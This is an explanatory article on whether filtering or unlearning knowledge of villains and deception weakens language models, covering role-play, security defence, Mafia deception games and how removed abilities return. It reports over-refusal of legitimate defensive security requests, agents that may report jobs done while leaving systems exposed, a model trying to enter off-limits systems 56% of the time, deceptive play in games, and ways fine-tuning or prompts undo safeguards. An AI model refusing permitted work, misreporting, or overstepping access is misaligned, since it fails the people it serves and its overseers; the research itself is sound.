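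Writing good villains may require some strengths of both base and post-trained models. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that switches between a base model and its post-trained version while writing. Its stories were comparable in quality to the post-trained model's, but their turning points and emotional intensity varied more. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses text from such a system to teach a post-trained model when to write more like a base model, which would help where the developer has not released the base model. Both aim at variety in general, and neither has an established effect on villains.

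### A withheld villain and an unlearned one

Developers can't infer from low villain scores what a model would lose if villains were filtered out of its training text. The assistants in these tests had presumably read about thousands of villains, and at least two of them could play one better when the researchers changed the models' method of selecting words. A model trained on the filtered text would not have that knowledge to draw on.

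The tests show what happens to a villain when a model is able to play him but holds back. As Jun and colleagues added immoral characters to a scene, the portrayal of goals and moral values declined most steeply, while personality traits such as extraversion held up well. A swindler, for example, may still be loud and talkative but no longer seem to want his victim's money.

A model trained without villains might fail in nearly the opposite way. It could pursue the con man's goal, which the profile in the prompt would supply, but might not produce an excuse that keeps a frightened woman on the telephone. The small models trained without medical text failed somewhat like this, filling the gap with confident material from neighbouring subjects. Nobody has tested this prediction by comparing the two kinds of villain side by side.

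A tester could ask a model to describe, in a narrator's voice, how Maeve might get into the tower, and then ask it to play her. This would help distinguish models that lack knowledge of villains from models that have it but don't use it. A model that lays out a clever plan and then has her scream at the door has the knowledge and isn't using it. A filtered model might do badly at both. Yi and colleagues conclude that the failure to play bad characters points to a limited understanding of psychology, but they never asked the models for an explanation, so their test can't support that conclusion. An assistant that plays a villain badly for the novelist might still give the psychology student an excellent account of manipulation.

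Yi and colleagues presented the published version of the paper in July 2026, with the same models and scores as the first version. It adds a warning that the results may not apply to games, historical figures or other languages. No scores for models released in 2026 appear to have been published, although assistants have changed a good deal since.

Almost none of this research used human readers. For that reason, Li and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the stories they measured. The three people who rated scenes for Jun and colleagues gave each one a single mark that combined fidelity with the quality of the dialogue, so their ratings can't show whether the villains were convincing. In a better study, novelists would compare pairs of scenes from the same model, one written normally and one with the suppressed traits amplified, and judge which villain could have fooled his victim.

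## Deployed models in security work and in judging deception

Security staff increasingly use language models to read logs, examine suspicious files and plan responses to attacks. They need a model that understands attackers but won't attack anybody. If the model lacks that understanding, a company under attack has less time to make up for it than a novelist who can rewrite a feeble con man herself.

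### What the sender wanted

Suppose a clerk reports an email that asked her to sign in to see an invoice, and admits that she entered her password. Recognising that the email is false is the easier task, and in the invented figures for the finance director's email, a model could do it fairly well without having read any impostors' messages. The security analyst also has to work out what the sender wanted, because that determines what to do first.

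If the sender of a fake invoice wanted the clerk's password, he will probably sign in as her, read her mail and write to the firm's customers in her name. The analyst should then change the password, look for sign-ins from unfamiliar places and warn the customers. If he wanted to install a program on her computer, a new password will help little, and the analyst should disconnect the machine from the network. A model that had learned only what honest invoices look like might tell the clerk to delete the email, which would leave the intruder with access to her mailbox.

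Knowing what intruders tend to do next helps both attackers and defenders, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can remove offensive skill without also removing defensive skill. If filtering works best on entire fields of knowledge, computer security is a poor candidate, because filtering out the whole field would also remove knowledge of defence.

Text written to help people defend software can also teach a model to attack it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to exploit a known flaw in a browser. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different one and exploited it instead. People publish flaws like these largely so that others can fix them. Removing the details from a model's training text would also make the model less useful to people who fix such flaws.

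### Refusals in a defence competition

Deployed assistants have this knowledge but refuse some requests for it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. They analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so rates for current models may be quite different.

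The models refused some of the most urgent work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But these rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words and that those requests accounted for only about an eighth of the refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause. Campbell and colleagues think the models react to how close a request's overall meaning is to something harmful. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole request predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used only suspicious words and claims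 of permission scored 0.57.

Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a suspicious word with a claim of permission, but the other rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

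Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so models may have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be one. If so, the models' knowledge of impostors led them to distrust honest people too. A model trained without text about impostors might be more likely to accept the students' claims, but it would also be more likely to accept the attackers'.

The refusal counts are rough because the researchers searched for refusals using text patterns and included vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional. A student who gets such an answer can reword the request, though that might not help with an unlearned model like the one that lost 38 points in computer security. An automated agent may not get a second try, and the researchers warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

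More recent figures tend to concern attacks. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused exploitation tasks in two or three runs out of five, but the paper was comparing GPT-5.4 with security models that its own researchers had trained.

### Keeping the knowledge and checking who asks

A developer can also leave the knowledge in a model and restrict who may use it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue switches off the external filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra security training and fewer refusals. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

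The company tested the effect on advanced requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the outside filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals must have come from GPT-5.6 Sol's own training.

Ignorance doesn't explain the refusals either. They are a clear case of suppression, because on a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit on steps. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the requests were far more specialised than a clerk's question about an email, so the results are weak evidence about everyday defence.

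OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026 with Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, followed by Blue users. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though the company declined to name them. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses more advanced requests, including those to build a working demonstration of an attack.

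OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Its system card describes Astra as less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, but that finding covers requests in general.

Restricting access to knowledge is easier to adjust than removing it. A developer can admit more people later, or be stricter with an account that looks risky, whereas adding knowledge that a model never learned requires more training. But the model can also use the knowledge it keeps, and OpenAI treats misuse by the model as a separate danger from misuse by customers. In simulated tests without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time.

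Astra is better at hacking but never tried to hack in the same tests. This suggests that training can make a model less likely to misuse knowledge without removing the knowledge. This is only one kind of test, though, and OpenAI later warned that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

Access limits also require the developer to run the model on its own computers. Casper and colleagues explain that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its external filters, and that the developer cannot reliably monitor how people use the copies.

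Even for a model that stays on the developer's computers, the approach would work less well for knowledge of fraud than for knowledge of hacking. People who do advanced security work often have an employer who can vouch for them, but fraudsters may call anyone with a phone. The worried son would again have no credentials to show, and the novelist couldn't claim to be defending anyone.

### Liars and detectors in a game of Mafia

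If the models that deceive best are also the best at detecting deception, removing one ability might weaken the other. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) scored ten models on both abilities, using a simplified version of the party game Mafia. The mafioso has killed a villager during the night. The detective knows who did it, but the surviving villager does not. The three players talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the villager has to decide which of them is lying.

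The researchers model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with a short formula:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If m and d are equal, or v is zero, the mafioso wins half the time. In an invented example where d is one unit higher than m, the mafioso wins 27% of games if v is 1 and 12% if v is 2.

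Across 14,000 games, the formula was much better than a constant guess of 50% at predicting results it had not been fitted to. The table gives the simpler win rates, each from 500 games in which the model played one role and the same set of partners played the others.

| Model | Deceiving (wins as mafioso) | Detecting (wins as villager) | Telling the truth (wins as detective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
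| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 83.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 57.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 56.0% | 22.6% |

Models that were better at deceiving also tended to be better at detecting deception, with a correlation of about 0.63 across ten models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, ranking third at deceiving and last at detecting. In one game it told the other players that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her.

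General ability at the game may explain much of the relationship. Success as the mafioso correlated even more strongly, at about 0.76, with success as the detective, whose job is to tell the truth. Both roles require a model to follow the rules and argue clearly. The three small open models at the bottom of the last column were also poor at deceiving. Without them, the correlation between deceiving and detecting drops to about 0.53, which could easily be due to chance with seven models.

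The scores also depend on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced their long prompt with one of about a dozen words, the models' new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the old ones. A model's deception score therefore predicted its detection score about as well as it predicted its deception score under a different prompt. The scores are too unstable to settle whether deceiving and detecting deception are separate abilities.

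No people played, so the study can't show how the models compare with humans. *The Traitors* (2025) cites meta-analyses in which people detected lies only slightly more often than chance, but those tasks differed from this game.

### Good judgement that goes unused

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, could resist deception while working on another task. Six models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, choose the best second-hand listing without falling for a scam, and pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. In some runs, an adviser played by GPT-5 gave them suggestions, having been secretly instructed to help or mislead them.

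Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the problems on average. Honest advice raised the overall average to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by 41 points. Doing well without advice did not reliably predict resistance to malicious advice (the correlation was 0.28, which could be due to chance). With only 24 problems, though, the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

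The researchers then asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Honest suggestions averaged 0.54 and malicious ones −0.47. So the models could often identify bad suggestions, but they had followed many of them in the original runs.

A reminder that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points, and a more elaborate procedure recovered 36. In that procedure, a copy of the model that hasn't seen the adviser's words rates the suggested action, and Bayes' rule is used to adjust a trust score that starts at 0.5. If the model would have chosen a different action on its own, the procedure follows the adviser only when the trust score is higher than the model's estimated success rate without advice.

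That rule is very cautious. In a task with a single decision, a positive rating of r raises the trust score to 0.5 + 0.25r². A model that succeeds 70% of the time without help will therefore overrule its own choice only for a suggestion rated about 0.9 or higher. Much of the improvement probably comes from ignoring advisers altogether. This fits the results with honest advisers, where the procedure removed 17 of the 20 points that their advice had added.

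Robinson and colleagues attribute the failures to naive trust. They suggest that training models to satisfy users may have caused this trust, but they did not compare the same model before and after that training.

The result is fairly reassuring for the office worker, because asking whether the finance director's email is genuine prompts the model to judge it. An agent that comes across the same email while paying the week's invoices might pay without judging it. A test of what a model loses when a developer removes its knowledge of villains should therefore include both situations. Otherwise, researchers might blame the removal for a failure that ordinary models share, or miss a loss that appears only when nobody asks the model to judge.

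### Whether learning to lie teaches detection

That experiment used GPT-5 for every adviser, so it can't show whether models that deceive better also resist deception better. Two studies of older models compare similar abilities, persuading and resisting persuasion. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that the most persuasive models, such as Mistral-Nemo, were also among the easiest to persuade. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), Falcon was the best persuader and GPT-4o the hardest to sway. But honest arguments can also persuade, and a model that never changes its answer may be rejecting every argument rather than detecting the deceptive ones.

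Results from other games are similarly mixed. *WOLF* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor, although detection was weak. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared models' deception in Mafia with that of human players, a useful baseline. However, a single model, GPT-4-Turbo, did all the detecting, so the comparison can't show whether skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception rise together.

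Even a strong correlation would not establish that removing deceivers' speech harms detection. An experiment that trained one skill and tested the other would give much better evidence. Costa and Vicente point out that their game produces statements already labelled as deceptive or truthful. A researcher could train one copy of a model on mafiosi's lines and another on an equal number of detectives' lines, then have both play the villager. If the first copy caught more liars, that would suggest examples of lying help a model recognise lies. The studies of three-year-olds tested the opposite direction, whether understanding other people leads children to lie to them.

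*AVCORP* (2026) describes a collection of text for training detectors. The text is labeled with the speaker's tactic and has notes on what the players believe about each other. A detector trained on it would learn from deceivers' own words, which a filter for villains would delete.

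## Whether the removed abilities return

After a developer removes a model's knowledge of con men, someone could restore it by training the model further on con men's speech or by putting that speech in the prompt. The model might also infer much of what con men do from the remaining training text. Further training is mainly a concern for open-weight models, though some companies also let customers fine-tune models that the company hosts.

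### Training on the missing text

*Deep Ignorance* reports an experiment in which models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology were then trained on 24,453 documents about it, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training defences. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have undone even the best unlearning and safety fine-tuning within several hundred steps, and often within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

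Companies also fine-tune models for innocent reasons. When the researchers trained the filtered models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology, the models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same. One would expect this if the models had never learned the subject, since articles on other topics wouldn't teach it to them.

But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Other attacks might work better than the ones it tried. The researchers put more hope in the scarcity of good training text, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Con men's speech is much easier to find, since crime novels, plays and trial reports are full of it. Even if a filter removed con men as thoroughly as it removed virology, reversing the removal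 would probably be cheaper.

The effects of filtering don't always last, either. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and another that found filtering out niche scientific topics gave no lasting protection.

### Hidden facts and lost facts

A model that fails to give a fact after unlearning may have lost the fact or may only have stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these cases apart. Under their strict definition, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights are not predictably different from what they would have been if the year were 1949.

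Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. If the held-back facts return, the model must have kept them. The measure is:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them, both after the retraining

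In an invented example, the original model scores 80%. The unlearned model scores 30% at first and 72% after retraining, so its recovery rate is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. A model that had really lost the facts would have to guess, and with four options per question it would score about 25%, for a recovery rate of about 31%.

The main tests used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts covered the dates of historical events, exam subjects and hazardous science. Retraining on 628 facts gave recovery rates of at least 88%. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger also tried making RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, but most of the forgotten dates still came back.

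The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on these. Facts from pretraining, which is where a model learns about con men, seem harder to remove.

The test works only for facts that can't be guessed from one another, and Deeb and Roger point out that it can't measure the loss of an ability such as coding. Manipulation is difficult to test for the same reason, since anyone who has learned half of a con man's excuses can guess many of the others. A model that produced the held-back excuses might have kept them or worked them out. Deeb and Roger name manipulating people as one of the dangers unlearning is supposed to address, but none of their tests cover it.

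### How many tokens recovery takes

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning by counting the tokens needed to reverse each. They fine-tuned models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while one trained with masking needed 3 times as many and one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering whole documents was therefore only slightly more durable than unlearning.

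In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made a similar comparison on models with up to about a billion parameters and added another method. They filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They call this suppression, but "counter-training" is a clearer name here because the method is meant to stop an ability from forming.

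The table shows how much higher the loss is for their largest models than for an unfiltered model. Loss on a question rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer.

| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
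| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with counter-training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

The model unlearned with RMU did worst on medical questions, but it recovered after only 150,000 tokens. A developer therefore can't judge how long a removal will last by how ignorant the model appears. RMU outlasted plain filtering here, perhaps because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered.

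Counter-training was about 20 times as durable as document filtering alone, and did less damage to biology than token filtering or RMU. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, it was only about three times as durable. Its advantage over token filtering also did not last on every measure. When the researchers continued the medical training well past the point of recovery, the counter-trained model answered medical questions about as well as the token-filtered one.

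The 2.09 million tokens are about the length of fifteen novels, which would be a modest amount of crime fiction for someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of villains. Counter-training mostly spared biology, but it is unclear whether it would spare a model's understanding of honest people. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so training against one disturbs the others. A model that represents liars and honest speakers in much the same way could have this problem throughout its training.

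These recovery figures seem hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. The filters and models differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered when it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that has had no extra training on them. Some of what a model learns from its first 100,000 tokens must be how such papers are written, including their layout, abbreviations and stock phrases. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, which a model can lack even if it has learned to write like a virologist.

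A model might also pick up the warm tone and constant urgency of con men's speech from a few transcripts, long before it learned which story persuades which victim.

Evidence on whether larger models recover more easily is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on protein sequences instead of words, with viral proteins filtered out of the training data. Larger models needed more tokens to recover, contrary to what the researchers expected. They learned faster, but filtering had left them further behind. Regaining ability on viral proteins also made the models worse at other proteins. In Glarou and Jaggi's language models, however, the tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as size increased, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.

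### Innocent training that restores the patter

A customer can also revive an unlearned ability by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn certain facts, then fine-tuned it on harmless text. Some of this text covered the same topic as the forgotten facts, and some had similar sentence structure. The text with similar structure consistently restored more of the forgotten facts. With one unlearning method, it brought back the forgotten keywords after a few training steps, while text on the same topic restored nothing even after many.

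The ability to imitate con men would be especially likely to return through ordinary fine-tuning, because con men copy the sentences of honest people. "I can hold this price for you until five o'clock" could come from a swindler or a furniture shop. If the shop fine-tuned an unlearned model on recordings of its sales calls, it might unintentionally restore some of the con man's patter. Nobody appears to have tested this with manipulative speech.

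### A character sheet in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* used an open-book test to find out whether filtered models could use knowledge they had never learned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the abstracts.

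Another defence, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the abstracts. It trains a finished model so that its internal state on harmful text ends up at a right angle to the original, while its state on harmless text stays the same. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of a harmful passage so that it can't use the content. Filtering doesn't disrupt that processing, so a filtered model that can read an ordinary scientific abstract can usually find an answer in one about viruses.

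However, training on the unrelated encyclopedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective. No model in the study, with any combination of defences, withstood further training on biology followed by questions with the abstracts in the prompt.

If knowledge of villains works like knowledge of biology in this respect, the novelist could get a filtered model to write her con man again by pasting in a character sheet. The sheet might include his history, what he wants from the widow, how he has fooled other people and a page of his lines. A fraudster could paste in the same sheet. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company running its own model could keep dangerous material in a database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. This could work for rare technical papers, but a user who wants a con man can write the character sheet himself.

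The danger from supplied text may also be greater for fraud than for biology. *Deep Ignorance* notes that when harmful information is easy to find, the model adds little, because a person could look it up. But a fraudster may already have a good script and lack the time to deliver it patiently to a thousand people. A filtered model that could follow the script would do that for him.

Circuit breaking would make this harder, but it would also make the model less useful to the people it is supposed to protect. When the office worker asks about the email from the finance director, she has to paste it into the prompt. If circuit breaking had scrambled the model's processing of fraudulent messages, the model might be unable to play the impostor or to judge his email. A filtered model could at least read the email and compare it with the bank's warnings, if someone supplied those too. This is an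 inference from how the method works, since the published tests covered only biology and harmful requests.

The open-book test shows that filtered models can find an answer in a passage, which is much easier than playing a part. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models repeated medical words from a question but almost always misused them. Those models were smaller and had only the question, with no explanation. The comparison suggests that a character sheet would have to explain the con man's methods as well as list his favourite phrases.

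The worried son may not know there is anything to supply, so he could restore much less than the novelist, who knows what she wants. A filtered model that didn't connect the evening calls with fraud would also have no reason to search the web for information about fraud. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their own field. They suggest the same may be true of models, though to their knowledge nobody has tested this directly in large ones.

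### French from English pages

GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps of it in English pages, which shows that a model may need very little text to pick up an ability. In one scrap that Rathi and Radford quote, a speaker says he is "not the cleverest man in the world" and adds in French that he is no imbecile.

Scraps of deception would be much more common in the filtered training data than stray French sentences. If a developer deleted every crime novel, fraud trial and collection of scam emails, the remaining love stories would still include husbands who hide their debts. A woman writing to an advice column might quote what her boyfriend says whenever she asks about the money he borrowed, and the columnist would explain what he was doing. With that explanation, the letter would teach a model more about deception than a stray French sentence teaches it about French, because the sentence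 comes with no grammar lesson.

These scraps could add up to a large amount of text. If deceivers' words made up one token in every 100,000 of a filtered corpus of 500 billion tokens, the model would still be trained on 5 million tokens of them, scattered through the corpus but equal in length to nearly forty novels. The proportion is invented, but a filter would have to be very thorough to get much below it, because ordinary people often lie, both in fiction and in life.

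The experiments on science give some reason to doubt that models can relearn much of a removed subject from the little text that remains. The filtered biology models scored close to chance when they could not see the answer options, although their training text must have contained some biology. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medicine became more effective as their models grew. They warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses, and they call for tests above 7 billion parameters.

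Excuses may also be easier to infer than medical facts, because ordinary stories show how frightened people respond to authority, while nothing in a cookery book implies the right dose of a drug. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter removes text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that improves medical ability. A similar filter for deception would remove text about liars and swindlers but probably keep a negotiation manual or an account of a poker game, either of which might teach a model to conceal its goals. Casper and colleagues list whether harmful abilities can emerge from harmless text as an open problem.

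### Tendencies and further training

Filtering did much less to prevent bad tendencies from returning. When *Deep Ignorance* tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, filtering gave only slight protection against fine-tuning and none against a prompt full of bad examples. The fine-tuning used 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests and ran for 1,218 steps, about an eighth as long as the longest attacks on the biology models. Some versions of the filtered model with added defences were no more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered model.

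Circuit breaking was an effective defence against both models' compliance with harmful requests. Training the models on answers that complied with such requests incompetently gave little protection.

*Deep Ignorance* conjectures that tendencies do not require precise knowledge. If so, filtering human villains out of the training data would probably not prevent a model from becoming threatening after further training or a few examples in a prompt. Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which had read very little about misaligned machines, became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. A model that became threatening in this way might still be bad at deceiving people.

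### The voice and the trick

The evidence suggests a conjecture that a model would recover a villain's voice before his skill at deception. One sentence describing a resentful officer who seems honest and wants to ruin his general could be enough for the model to produce an Iago who sounds right. If the model can't infer the skill from ordinary text, it might need many more examples to make Iago hint at his accusation and then seem reluctant to explain, so that Othello demands to hear it.

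Models needed far less text to relearn how to predict medical papers than *Deep Ignorance* used in trying to restore facts about biology, which fits this conjecture. But none of those experiments involved a character, and the conjecture could be wrong in either direction. A capable model might infer the skill from what it knows of jealous husbands, in which case the short description would restore everything. Or a model that had never read a villain's speech might give the officer cruel aims but have him pursue them without deceit, telling Othello that he wants him ruined.

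To find out whether the removed abilities return, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes con men. They would give both models a one-paragraph description of a con man, then ten sample conversations, then a hundred, and finally fine-tune them on several thousand. At each stage, novelists would judge whether the con man each model portrayed matched his description, and fraud investigators would judge whether his victim would plausibly have believed him. The test scenes would need to involve different frauds from the samples so that the models could not simply copy them.

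The important result would be the gap between the two models at each stage, because the samples would improve the unfiltered model as well. If the conjecture is right, the novelists would stop seeing a difference after the first paragraph, while the investigators would keep seeing one until the filtered model had been given many conversations. If both gaps closed after the first paragraph, the filter would have done very little to hinder the novelist or protect the widow. If neither gap closed even after fine-tuning, the removal would be durable, and the novelist would need a model that had kept its knowledge of villains.
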